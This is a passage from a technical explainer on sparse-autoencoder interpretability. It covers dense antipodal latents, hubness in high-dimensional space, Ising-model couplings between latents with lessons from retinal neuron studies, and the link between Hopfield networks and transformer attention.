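Gao and colleagues found latents as frequent as A, and the same ones appeared in autoencoders they trained in different ways on GPT-2 Small. One was active on about 40 per cent of tokens and became stronger later in the text, while another was active on about 35 per cent and was strongest near the beginning. A third, active on about 20 per cent, responded to repetitive sequences. Some had a partner with a nearly opposite decoder direction and no clear meaning. Gao and colleagues suspected that these partners were a training failure and only cancelled out spurious activity.

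Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents, which are active on more than a tenth of tokens, are an accident of training. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents' decoder directions from the activation vectors and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, many dense latents appeared again. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

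This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the language model's activation vectors. It does not show that the model uses what they reflect, since an autoencoder might learn dense latents for any high-variance direction. The evidence also concerns a whole subspace rather than individual latents. Sun and colleagues note that an autoencoder can reconstruct a dense subspace equally well from several sets of directions, so a particular dense latent may be a mixture of the model's own features.

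Most of the dense latents come in antipodal pairs. To measure this, the researchers multiplied the cosine between two latents' encoder directions by the cosine between their decoder directions. The score is 1 if the encoder directions are exactly opposite and the decoder directions are too, and most dense latents had a partner with a score above 0.9. In the toy model of superposition, an antipodal pair consists of two different features that share a line. Here a pair of latents seems to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. Because a latent's activity cannot be negative, the autoencoder needs one latent for the positive values and another for the negative values.

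One such quantity can therefore produce two apparent hubs. If its two latents are each active on 40 per cent of tokens and never fire together, both have high raw co-occurrence counts with nearly every other latent. But their phi with each other is −0.67, because they share no tokens, whereas independent latents would share 16 per cent.

### Would a dense latent be a hub for a functional reason?

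Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six classes.

| Class | What the latents track or do |
|---|---|
| Position | Track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text |
| Context-binding | Follow a main idea of the text, which differs between texts |
| Nullspace | Lie along directions that have little direct effect on the next token; some affect how certain the prediction is |
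| Alphabet | Raise or lower the scores of next tokens that start with a particular letter |
| Meaningful-word | Distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words |
| PCA | Reconstruct the direction in which activation vectors vary most |

Latents that fire on meaningful words would probably remain hubs after a correction for base rates. A latent for "dog" fires on a noun, so it and a latent for meaningful words should fire together more often than chance. But this overlap follows from grammar and does not show that the model needs one latent to produce the other.

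The best causal evidence concerns the nullspace latents. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of several of these latents from the model's activation vectors and measured the entropy of its predictions, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. Some removals changed the entropy much more than removing randomly chosen latents did. The effect probably comes from a normalisation step that rescales the whole activation vector before the prediction. If the vector has a large component along a direction that barely affects the output directly, this step shrinks everything else and makes the prediction less certain. Most of the effect disappeared when they held the scaling fixed. These latents can therefore influence predictions about any subject, but they act on the output and need not have strong links to other latents.

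Context-binding latents are perhaps the most interesting candidates for hubs. One antipodal pair in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and used another language model to judge which latent the continuation resembled. For the pairs that worked best, 2 to 5 per cent of cases were judged unclear when the continuation was compared with examples from the same text, but 53 to 80 per cent when the examples came from other texts.

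One explanation is that these directions work as registers that hold the current topic. Many later computations would then depend on them, which would be a functional reason to call them hubs. But such a latent would fire with casino latents in one text and healthcare latents in another, so over a large collection of texts it could fire with any one of them about as often as expected by chance. A co-activation graph might therefore miss the latents that best fit the idea of a hub. The researchers could not rule out that these latents represent a general property that is hard to describe, and they explained fewer than half of all dense latents.

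Position latents may also help with many predictions, such as when to end a sentence, but the evidence for them is mainly correlational. Alphabet latents affect many possible next tokens rather than many latents. Sun and colleagues found no clear interpretation for the PCA latents.

### Hubs from high-dimensional geometry

Hubs can also appear in a graph built without any information about firing. Suppose a researcher lists, for each latent, the $k$ other latents with the nearest decoder directions, and links the latent to those on its list. A latent's $k$-occurrence, $N_k$, is the number of lists it appears in. The average is always $k$, but a few latents may appear in far more lists than the rest.

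Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, showed that this happens with random points. They drew 10,000 points from a normal distribution and linked each to its five nearest neighbours. They measured how uneven the values of $N_5$ were using skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive if a few values are very high. The skewness was 0.12 in three dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100, where some points were among the five nearest neighbours of hundreds of others.

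In 100 dimensions, nearly all points lie about 10 units from the centre, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The average squared distance from a point to the others is its own squared distance from the centre plus 100. This is about 200 for a typical point and about 174 for one that is two standard deviations closer to the centre. This small difference is about one standard deviation of the squared distances, and it matters because nearest neighbours come from the extreme low end of that distribution. In a normal distribution, about 5 in 10,000 values lie more than 3.3 standard deviations below the mean, and about 107 in 10,000 lie more than 2.3 below it. A point slightly closer to the centre can therefore be a near neighbour of very many others.

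In 50 real datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found that hubs tended to lie near the centres of clusters rather than the centre of all the data. They also shuffled each coordinate separately, as in the null model for firing. This usually made the hubs stronger in high-dimensional data, because it removed correlations that had confined the points to fewer effective dimensions.

Hubs do not appear if the points follow a normal distribution around the origin and are compared by cosine, because no direction is then more central than any other. They also do not appear if the graph links all pairs closer than a fixed distance. Decoder directions are usually compared by cosine, but Li and colleagues found that the directions form an uneven, clustered cloud, so latents near the centre of a cluster could still become hubs.

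In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) found both kinds of hub in five language models, but among tokens rather than latents. They first listed the ten most probable next tokens for each of 50,000 short texts. The hubs were common tokens such as "the" and "and", and the correlation between their $k$-occurrence and their frequency was at least 0.63. The models were also more accurate when their top prediction was a hub. For one set of texts, Pythia was right 39 per cent of the time when it predicted a hub and 28 per cent of the time otherwise.

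Nielsen and colleagues then compared the tokens' vectors in the output matrix with each other by Euclidean distance. The hubs were now mostly "junk" tokens, such as long runs of spaces, and their $k$-occurrence did not correlate with frequency. The model predicts by comparing texts with tokens and does not use the distances between tokens, so hubs in those distances can mislead a researcher about how it makes predictions.

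### Testing for dependence

A latent might simply fire often, simply be central in the space of decoder directions, or be one that other latents causally depend on, and identifying each case requires a different measurement.

| Measurement | Only frequent | Only geometrically central | Others depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link strength above the base-rate null model | Near zero | No prediction | Often high, but can be near zero |
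| $k$-occurrence among decoder directions | No prediction | Far above $k$ | No prediction |
| Effect of ablation on later latents, compared with a matched control | Near zero | Near zero | Large for many latents |

Only the ablation tests dependence directly. Removing any large part of an activation vector can disturb later layers, so the control should be a latent with similar frequency and strength. In the entropy experiment, Sun and colleagues used 50 random latents as their control, but few latents in a dictionary are dense, so these were probably a poor match. Holding the normalisation fixed gives more convincing evidence than this comparison because it tests a specific route for the effect.

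The ablation experiment must also measure effects on latents in later layers or on later tokens. A standard encoder calculates all latents for a token from the same activation vector, so one latent cannot cause another to fire at that layer and token. A link in a single-layer co-activation graph can therefore only suggest where to look for dependence.

Winnicki and colleagues build a separate graph that connects latents in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B to latents in layer 21 through a transcoder, a sparse model that learns to predict one layer's activation vectors from another's. A link requires the earlier latent, the transcoder unit and the later latent to all be active. This makes the link a more specific candidate for a mechanism than co-activation alone, but testing it still requires ablating the earlier latent and checking whether the later one stops firing.

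## Can an energy function describe which features fire together?

A hub latent can make two other latents fire together even if nothing else connects them. To separate indirect links from direct ones, researchers need a model of the whole firing pattern, and the Ising model is the simplest one that includes interactions. It describes a magnet as atoms that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours or oppose them. For latents, "up" means active and "down" means inactive.

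Every distribution over firing patterns defines an energy, which is the negative log-probability of each pattern. But the number of possible patterns grows from 1,024 for ten latents to about $10^{30}$ for 100, which is too many to measure the probability of each one. The Ising model can be fitted using only how often each latent fires and how often each pair fires together.

### The least structured distribution

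Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it is silent. The firing rates determine the average of each $s_i$, and the pairwise correlations determine the average of each product $s_i s_j$. Many distributions agree with these averages. The maximum-entropy principle selects the one with the largest entropy,

$$S = -\sum_s P(s) \ln P(s),$$

which spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. It therefore adds no assumptions about groups of three or more latents.

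To find this distribution, we attach a multiplier to each condition: $h_i$ for the average of $s_i$, $J_{ij}$ for the average of $s_i s_j$, and $\lambda$ for the requirement that probabilities add up to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every $P(s)$ is zero:

$$-\ln P(s) - 1 + \lambda + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij} s_i s_j = 0 .$$

Solving for $P(s)$ gives the Ising model,

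$$P(s) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij} s_i s_j\Big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The energy is the expression in brackets with its sign reversed. *Statistical physics of pairwise probability models* (2009) explains that the multipliers keep their names from magnetism, with $h_i$ as fields and $J_{ij}$ as couplings. A negative field favours silence. A positive coupling makes it more likely that two latents are in the same state, and a negative one that they are in different states.

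With only two latents, the coupling follows directly from the four counts:

$$J = \tfrac{1}{4} \ln \frac{n_{11} n_{00}}{n_{10} n_{01}} .$$

The invented latents A and B, which fire together on 50 of 10,000 tokens, have a coupling of 1.04 and fields of −1.04 and −1.59. The very rare pair that fires together on only one token has a coupling of 2.3, so couplings, like PMI, can exaggerate the importance of rare coincidences.

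### Fitting the couplings

With more latents, $Z$ is a sum over every possible pattern, which is impossible to calculate for a large dictionary. The usual way around this is pseudo-likelihood. If two patterns differ only in the state of latent $i$, $Z$ cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, and

$$P(s_i = 1 \mid \text{all others}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-2h_i - 2\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij} s_j\big)} .$$

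This is a logistic regression that predicts one latent from all the others. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) fitted one such regression per unit, then averaged the two estimates of each coupling, one from each of the units it connects.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, applied the Ising model to latents. They forced the two estimates to agree during fitting and penalised large couplings, a form of regularisation. The penalty matters because a dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, and most pairs of rare latents share few tokens or none.

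### Correlation without a coupling

Suppose three units form a chain, with couplings of 1 between neighbours, no coupling between the two ends and no fields. The probability of a pattern is then proportional to

$$e^{s_1 s_2} \, e^{s_2 s_3} .$$

The two products $s_1 s_2$ and $s_2 s_3$ can each be 1 or −1, and they are independent of each other. The average of each is

$$\frac{e - e^{-1}}{e + e^{-1}} = \tanh(1) \approx 0.76 .$$

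Because $s_2^2 = 1$, the product of the two end units is $s_1 s_3 = (s_1 s_2)(s_2 s_3)$, and its average is $\tanh(1)^2 \approx 0.58$. Each unit is active half the time, so this average is also the correlation between the ends. They are strongly correlated although they have no direct coupling to each other. When the middle unit is active, each end is active with probability 0.88, whatever the other end does.

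Real neurons behave similarly. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues fitted Ising models to cells in a salamander retina. Two of the cells had a coupling of only −0.02 but a correlation of 0.11, because both had strong couplings to a third cell. Another pair had a coupling of 0.13 but almost no correlation, because a third cell's influence offset the coupling.

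In an Ising model, a coupling is zero exactly when two units are independent given the states of all the other units in the data. If a researcher left out the middle unit of the chain, the fitted coupling between the ends would be 0.66 and would reproduce their behaviour perfectly. *Ising models for networks of real neurons* notes that an unobserved neuron also creates three-way interactions among the neurons coupled to it. A dictionary of latents always leaves something out, such as the genre of the document, so a coupling is direct only relative to the latents in the fit.

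### Three ways to cover a curve

Language models represent some continuous concepts, such as dates and temperatures, along manifolds. A latent has only one decoder direction, so an autoencoder needs several latents to reconstruct a curve. Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways the autoencoder can divide the reconstruction among them.

| Regime | Which latents fire | Couplings within the group |
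|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same small group everywhere on the manifold | Positive |
| Shattering | A different latent, or very few, in each region | Strongly negative |
| Dilution | Overlapping sets of latents that change gradually along the manifold | Mixed |

Bhalla and colleagues use "tiling" for both shattering and dilution, since in both cases latents specialise in regions. For the days of the week, shattering would mean one latent for each day. These latents would never fire on the same token, so an ordinary co-activation graph would not link them. Bhalla and colleagues therefore cluster latents by the size of their couplings and ignore the sign, which puts latents that strongly exclude each other in the same group.

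To classify a group, they average the signs of its couplings. The result is close to 1 for capture, close to −1 for shattering and in between for dilution. They also compare the number of latents with the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, because capture should need no more latents than dimensions.

The couplings for capture are positive only if every latent in the group is active everywhere on the manifold, which is not always possible. For example, a circle centred on the origin lies in two dimensions, but two latents can reach at most the part of it between their directions, because a latent's activity cannot be negative. Four latents that point right, left, up and down can cover the whole circle. The right and left latents never fire together, so even this compact set of coordinates has some negative couplings.

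Negative couplings are also hard to measure in ordinary text, because it takes a lot of data to show that two rare latents fire together less often than they would by chance. With too little data, regularisation shrinks the coupling towards zero.

### Forty-eight known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues first tested these ideas on synthetic data built from known manifolds. They made six versions of each of eight shapes (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments) and placed these 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, each in its own randomly oriented subspace. Each input was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on this data, varying the number of active latents from 3 to 25.

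To measure capture, they selected a few latents for each manifold and checked how well those latents alone reconstructed it. Reconstruction was best with about four active latents. With fewer, the autoencoders used the same latents for unrelated manifolds, and with many more, several redundant latents fired at each point.

The best score came with four active latents, an average of one for each manifold in the input. A sphere needs three coordinates, so this score can't mean that the autoencoder fully captured most of the shapes. The couplings formed the clearest blocks, one per manifold, when roughly 8 to 16 latents were active. This range makes sense because four of the shapes together occupy about ten dimensions on average.

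The blocks are good evidence that couplings can recover groups when the correct groups are known. But Bhalla and colleagues also want the Ising model to distinguish latents that share a manifold from latents for different concepts that often occur together. The synthetic data can't test this, because the manifolds in each input were chosen at random. In real text, snow and Christmas would remain related even after accounting for every other latent, unless one of those latents explained the connection. So a coupling between their latents would not mean that the latents share a manifold.

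### Latents in Llama

For the test on a language model, Bhalla and colleagues used layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five types of autoencoder: a standard one with a sparsity penalty, JumpReLU (which learns an activity threshold for each latent), TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka (which learns nested dictionaries that can each reconstruct the input). Each autoencoder had about 32,000 or 65,000 latents, and the researchers analysed the autoencoders that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance.

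None of the autoencoder types captured manifolds compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as the researchers allowed more latents for each manifold, well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. On the manifold for years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they fired every ten years, while others followed the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by Goodfire, the AI company where much of this work took place, gives the example of temperature, with a latent for cold weather at one end and a latent for extreme heat at the other. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current autoencoders mostly dilute manifolds.

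They then compared five ways to measure how closely two latents are related: the cosine between decoder directions, conditional co-activation, the correlation between activity strengths, PMI and Ising couplings. A good measure should be high for two latents in the same manifold and low for two in different manifolds. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the manifolds most clearly, while the cosine and the correlation between strengths failed to separate them.

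This comparison covers only three latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature), so just nine of the 36 pairs are within a manifold. The researchers also chose these latents with the help of labelled data, so the test does not show how the measures perform across a whole dictionary. Conditional co-activation, which is much easier to calculate, did about as well as the Ising model, so there is little evidence here that removing indirect correlations makes a difference. The success of conditional co-activation also suggests that the chosen latents often fired together, because the measure would be zero for latents that never do.

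In a larger search, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias in a BatchTopK dictionary without using labels. It also found an unexpected group that tracks the degree of measurement error and uncertainty in scientific texts. These results are a useful source of hypotheses, but Bhalla and colleagues call such recovery "possible but unreliable". Many latents respond to more than one concept, which blurs the couplings, and diluted manifolds don't form well-defined clusters. Bhalla and colleagues therefore also check whether a group's activity varies mainly along a few directions. They regard the procedure as a workaround until someone builds a method that looks for manifolds directly.

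Bhalla and colleagues also moved activation vectors along several manifolds and found that the model's predictions changed smoothly, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. This is causal evidence that the model uses the manifolds, but the experiment doesn't test whether the groups of latents correspond to parts of the model's computation.

Xu ran such a test on attention heads. He grouped heads by their couplings, ablated a group and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads. In OLMo 1B, a small language model, ablating a group of five heads raised the loss on repeated sequences by 1.85. Ablating each of five random sets from the same layer raised it by 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.69. Before ablation, the model predicted only 1 per cent of these tokens correctly, so this result is weak evidence about a skill the model has. Groups from OLMo 1B and Pythia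 1B also passed tests on ordinary text. In a third model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, the grouping was about three standard deviations better than chance, yet ablating the group improved the model's predictions.

### Dependence that the autoencoder creates

The signs of couplings may reflect the autoencoder as much as the language model. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders with a sparsity penalty on points from a circle. With more latents, the autoencoders divided the circle into smaller arcs, and the loss could keep falling as the number of latents reached the dozens. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped improving early and did not tile the shape. A fairly small change in the geometry can therefore determine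 whether the latents exclude each other.

TopK autoencoders create negative dependence whatever the geometry. Let $x_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and 0 otherwise. Exactly $k$ latents are active on every token, so the sum of all $x_j$ is always $k$. A constant has zero covariance with everything, which means that

$$0 = \mathrm{Cov}\Big(x_i, \sum_j x_j\Big) = \mathrm{Var}(x_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j) .$$

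The covariances of each latent with all the others therefore add up to minus its own variance.

If the effect were spread evenly over 32,768 equally common latents with 64 active at a time, each pair would fire together 1.6 per cent less often than independent latents. With 512 latents and four active, as in some of the synthetic tests, the figure would be 25 per cent. But the effect can be uneven. When a latent for cooking is active, it leaves 63 places for other latents instead of 64. If five more latents than usual from the same topic are active with it, six fewer must be active in the rest of the dictionary. Any group of latents that fire together must therefore displace others, even if the language model's own features for the two groups' topics are unrelated.

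BatchTopK relaxes this rule. During training, it keeps the largest activities across a whole batch of tokens, so $k$ is only the average number per token. If $N$ is the number of active latents on a token, the general formula is

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = \mathrm{Cov}(x_i, N) - \mathrm{Var}(x_i) .$$

The first term on the right is zero for TopK. For BatchTopK, it is positive for latents that fire mostly on tokens with many active latents, and it can be large enough to make the whole sum positive. After training, BatchTopK autoencoders usually apply a fixed threshold, so tokens no longer compete for places. The exact rule then no longer holds, though the learned dictionary may still reflect some competition.

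The TopK rule applies to covariances and does not determine the couplings, which have a different problem. If we know the states of all the other latents, we can work out the last one by counting. If 63 others are active, it must be active, and if 64 are, it must be silent. A logistic regression can therefore predict perfectly by giving every pair the same large negative coupling, regardless of what the latents represent.

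TopK fixes the number of active latents, as Bhalla and colleagues mention, so the data don't determine even the sign of a coupling. We can add any number to all of one latent's couplings and adjust its field to compensate, and the probability of every allowed pattern stays the same. Which of these equivalent solutions we get depends on the regularisation. The theorem that Bhalla and colleagues cite for reading couplings as direct dependence also requires every pattern to have a positive probability. TopK violates this condition because any pattern with the wrong number of active latents has probability zero.

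Some contrasts between couplings don't depend on the choice, so the blocks in the synthetic test can still be meaningful. The signs, which distinguish capture from shattering, are less reliable. The problem is milder for BatchTopK and for fits that include only part of a dictionary, because the number of active latents can vary in both cases.

### What the retina showed

Schneidman and colleagues faced many of the same questions with real neurons. They recorded 40 cells in a salamander's retina while playing films of natural scenes, and noted which cells fired in each 20-millisecond window. Most pairs were only weakly correlated. Yet ten cells fired in the same window several times a minute. If the cells fired independently, that would happen about once every three weeks.

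For groups of ten cells, the researchers could measure the probabilities of all 1,024 patterns and compare them with the Ising model's predictions. They measured the total correlation in a group, including interactions among three or more cells, by subtracting the cells' actual entropy from the entropy they would have if they were independent. This difference is called the multi-information, and an Ising model with ten fields and 45 couplings accounted for about 90 per cent of it.

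Schneidman and colleagues also tried a model in which cells responded independently to the film, so that all correlation came from the shared stimulus. It did worse than the Ising model in 232 of 250 groups, even though it had around 10,000 parameters. This is evidence against one common cause, the film, as the full explanation. It does not mean that the couplings are physical connections between cells, and they say that their model makes no assumptions about the mechanism. They describe the link to the Ising model as "not an analogy or a metaphor, but rather an exact mapping". The mapping is exact because maximum entropy leads to the same formula, and it holds for any units with two states.

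Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, warned that good results on small groups may not carry over to large ones. They measured the share of the multi-information that a pairwise model misses. For a small enough group of $N$ units, this share is proportional to $N - 2$, whatever the true distribution is. The share is always low in such groups because several units rarely fire at once, so a good fit to a small group is almost no evidence that the model will fit a large one.

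The crossover comes at about

$$N_c = \frac{1}{\text{average probability that a unit is active}} .$$

A cell that fires once per second is active in 2 per cent of 20-millisecond windows, so the crossover for such cells is at 50 cells. Schneidman and colleagues had extrapolated from small groups to predict that networks of about 200 cells would be very strongly ordered. Roudi and colleagues found that this kind of extrapolation eventually implies that adding cells lowers the total entropy, which is impossible.

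In a dictionary of 32,768 latents with 64 active per token, the average latent fires on 0.2 per cent of tokens and the crossover is at 512 latents. A good Ising fit to a few dozen typical latents would therefore be uninformative about the whole dictionary. A larger fit would be more informative, but nobody can check it the same way, by measuring the probability of every pattern.

A pairwise model can fit a large network well even if the network's units don't interact in pairs. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) studied simulated networks whose units interact only in threes or fours. With enough of these interactions, a pairwise model fitted almost perfectly. The units had formed clusters that changed state together, so linking each unit to one representative of its cluster was enough to describe them. Latents that group by topic could produce the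 same result.

### Criticality without tuning

Energy functions have also led to the more ambitious claim that biological networks operate at a critical point. A magnet's critical point is the temperature at which it is about to lose its magnetisation, and there it fluctuates on every scale. The evidence for networks was often that their firing patterns followed Zipf's law, meaning that the probability of each pattern is proportional to one divided by its rank, counting from the most common.

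*Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010) connects Zipf's law to energy. Under this law, the number of patterns up to a given energy grows exactly as fast as the probability of each one falls. No energy level dominates, so the system ranges widely between common and rare patterns. A magnet does this only at one temperature, which suggested that evolution might have tuned biological networks to a special point.

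Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013), in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*, found a simpler explanation. Suppose $N$ units never interact, but all fire with the same probability $q$, which varies evenly between 0 and 1 over time. A particular pattern with $K$ active units then has probability

$$\int_0^1 q^K (1-q)^{N-K} \, dq = \frac{1}{(N+1)\binom{N}{K}} .$$

The last factor, $\binom{N}{K}$, is the number of patterns with $K$ active units. Each pattern's probability is therefore inversely proportional to the number of patterns with the same $K$, which is the balance that Zipf's law requires. This balance arises whenever a hidden variable affects many units and varies enough.

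Schwab and colleagues proved this for a broad class of models in the limit of many units. In simulations with 100 units, the law held over a hundredfold range of variation in the hidden variable and failed only when that variation was very small. The law also held in their simulation of a fly's motion-sensitive neuron, driven by the same moving image as the real one. *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2016) gives a simpler derivation that covers more kinds of data, and methods to check whether this explanation applies to a particular dataset.

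A system can also be at its critical point without observably following Zipf's law. *Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components* (2023) examined a standard type of Ising model, in which every unit interacts with every other, set exactly to its critical temperature. The fluctuations were too small to make Zipf's law observable, although the rarest patterns might still follow it.

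In text, topic and genre are obvious hidden variables, and each affects thousands of latents. Zipf's law among the latents' firing patterns would therefore be poor evidence that training had tuned the network to a critical point. Schwab and colleagues suggest reducing the variation in the suspected hidden variable and checking whether the law breaks down. For a language model, a researcher could compare a mixed collection of texts with a collection from a single genre.

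## What would it take for a network to have attractors?

An Ising model describes which firing patterns are common, but not which are stable. A pattern is stable only if the rule that turns each state of the network into the next one returns the network to that pattern after a disturbance.

### Fixed points, attractors and basins

A simple example is the rule "square the number". It leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so both are fixed points. Applied repeatedly to 0.9, it gives 0.81, 0.66 and 0.43 and approaches 0. Applied repeatedly to 1.1, it gives 1.21, 1.46 and 2.14 and keeps growing. Nearby numbers move towards 0 but away from 1, so only 0 is an attractor. Its basin consists of all numbers between −1 and 1.

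*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The set can be a single point, a repeating cycle or a continuous curve. On a curve of fixed points, the network corrects a push away from the curve but not a push along it.

Nobody can follow a large network from every starting state, so the usual shortcut is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises as the network runs. For the squaring rule, the distance from 0 is such a quantity within the basin. If a system has finitely many states and every change lowers the quantity, the system must eventually stop, though not necessarily at the state we want.

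### The Hopfield network

The physicist John Hopfield used this argument in 1982 to build a memory. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, gives a modern derivation. The network has $N$ units, each in state $s_i = 1$ or $-1$, and a coupling $J_{ij}$ between every two units. The couplings are symmetric, so $J_{ij} = J_{ji}$, and no unit has a coupling to itself. At each step, the network picks one unit, adds up its input

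$$u_i = \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij} s_j ,$$

and gives the unit the same sign as this input. The energy is

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij} s_i s_j .$$

Flipping unit $i$ changes the energy by $2 s_i u_i$, where $s_i$ is the unit's state before the flip and $u_i$ is its input. A unit flips only if $s_i$ and $u_i$ have opposite signs, so every flip lowers the energy.

To store $p$ patterns $\xi^1, \dots, \xi^p$, Hopfield's rule strengthens the coupling between two units for every pattern in which they agree and weakens it for every pattern in which they differ:

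$$J_{ij} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\mu=1}^{p} \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu .$$

Suppose four units store the single pattern (+, +, −, −). Units 1 and 2 then have a coupling of 1/4, as do units 3 and 4, and all other couplings are −1/4. If we flip the first unit, the state is (−, +, −, −) and the energy is 0. The input to unit 1 is

$$u_1 = \tfrac{1}{4}(1) - \tfrac{1}{4}(-1) - \tfrac{1}{4}(-1) = 0.75 ,$$

so the unit flips back to + and the energy falls to −1.5. The other three units already agree with their inputs, so the network restores the pattern whichever unit it picks first.

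The same is true for any single error, which puts five of the 16 possible states in the pattern's basin. Another five lead to the mirror image (−, −, +, +), which also has an energy of −1.5 although nobody stored it. The remaining six states differ from the pattern in two units, and the order of the updates determines where they end up.

The proof requires symmetric couplings and updates of one unit at a time. If two units have a coupling of −1 and update simultaneously, they can alternate forever between (+, +) and (−, −). If the couplings are asymmetric, so that unit 1 copies unit 2 while unit 2 takes the opposite state to unit 1, the network cycles through all four states even with one update at a time, so no energy can fall at every step.

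Hopfield's energy has the same form as that of an Ising model without fields, but its couplings are the weights that move the network from one state to the next. In an Ising model fitted to latents, the couplings only summarise which latents fired together.

### How many patterns fit

When a network of $N$ units stores many patterns, the patterns interfere with each other, much like features in superposition. If the network is in one of its stored patterns, that pattern adds an input of 1 towards each unit's correct state. The other patterns add random input with a combined variance of about $p/N$, where $p$ is the number of stored patterns. At $p/N = 0.138$, the random input would outweigh the correct input in about 0.4 per cent of units.

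Each wrong unit adds to the errors in the other units' inputs. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky later included this feedback in their calculation and found that recall breaks down at about 0.138 patterns per unit. Dehghani stresses that this limit applies to very large networks without noise that store random patterns by Hopfield's rule. It also allows a few wrong units in the recalled pattern. For 1,000 units, the limit is about 138 patterns, but it falls to roughly 72 if a given pattern must be recalled without any error.

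Even below the limit, some attractors are not memories. If each unit takes the majority value from three stored patterns, the resulting mixture can be stable, although its energy is higher than that of a single pattern. Showing that a network state is an attractor therefore does not show that it represents anything in particular.

### From Hopfield networks to attention

Hopfield's energy can also be written, up to a constant, as a sum of squares, with one term for how well the current state matches each pattern. In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016), Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a steeper function $F$:

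$$E = -\sum_\mu F\Big(\sum_i \xi_i^\mu s_i\Big) .$$

In a network of 100 units, the inner sum is 100 for a perfect match and typically about 10 in size for an unrelated pattern. Squaring makes the perfect match count 100 times as much as an unrelated one, and the fourth power makes it count 10,000 times as much, so one good match can outweigh many poor ones. The number of patterns a network can store grows as $N^{n-1}$ with $F(x) = x^n$, and exponentially with $N$ when $F$ is an exponential function.

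Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential version to states and patterns that are arbitrary vectors. If $q$ is the state and $k_1, \dots, k_K$ are the stored patterns, the energy, up to a constant, is

$$E(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}|q|^2 - \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_{\mu} e^{\beta k_\mu \cdot q} ,$$

and the update replaces the state with a weighted average of the patterns:

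$$q_{\text{new}} = \sum_\mu p_\mu k_\mu , \qquad p_\mu = \frac{e^{\beta k_\mu \cdot q}}{\sum_\nu e^{\beta k_\nu \cdot q}} .$$

The weights $p_\mu$ are called a softmax, and a larger $\beta$ concentrates them on the best match. The energy cannot rise because its second term, including the minus sign, curves downwards everywhere and so never goes above its tangent lines. Replacing this term with its tangent at the current state therefore gives an upper bound on the energy. The bound equals the energy at the current state and is lowest at $q_{\text{new}}$, so the energy at $q_{\text{new}}$ is no higher than before.

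An attention head in a transformer uses almost the same formula. It computes a query $q$ for the current token and a key $k_\mu$ and a value $v_\mu$ for each token it can attend to, all with $d$ numbers in the simplest case. Its output is

$$\sum_\mu p_\mu v_\mu , \qquad p_\mu = \frac{e^{k_\mu \cdot q / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_\nu e^{k_\nu \cdot q / \sqrt{d}}} .$$

This equals one Hopfield update if $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$ and every value equals its key. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) gets this match by replacing the learned query, key and value matrices with identity matrices. Ramsauer and colleagues allow one more matrix, which transforms the result into values after the update.

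A single update may not reach an attractor. Suppose the stored patterns are the numbers 1 and −1. The update is then $q_{\text{new}} = \tanh(\beta q)$. If $\beta = 2$ and the state starts at 0.3, it moves to 0.54, then 0.79, then 0.92, and approaches 0.96. If $\beta = 10$, the first update from the same start reaches 0.995. If $\beta = 0.5$, the state approaches 0, the average of the two patterns, so the final state no longer distinguishes between them.

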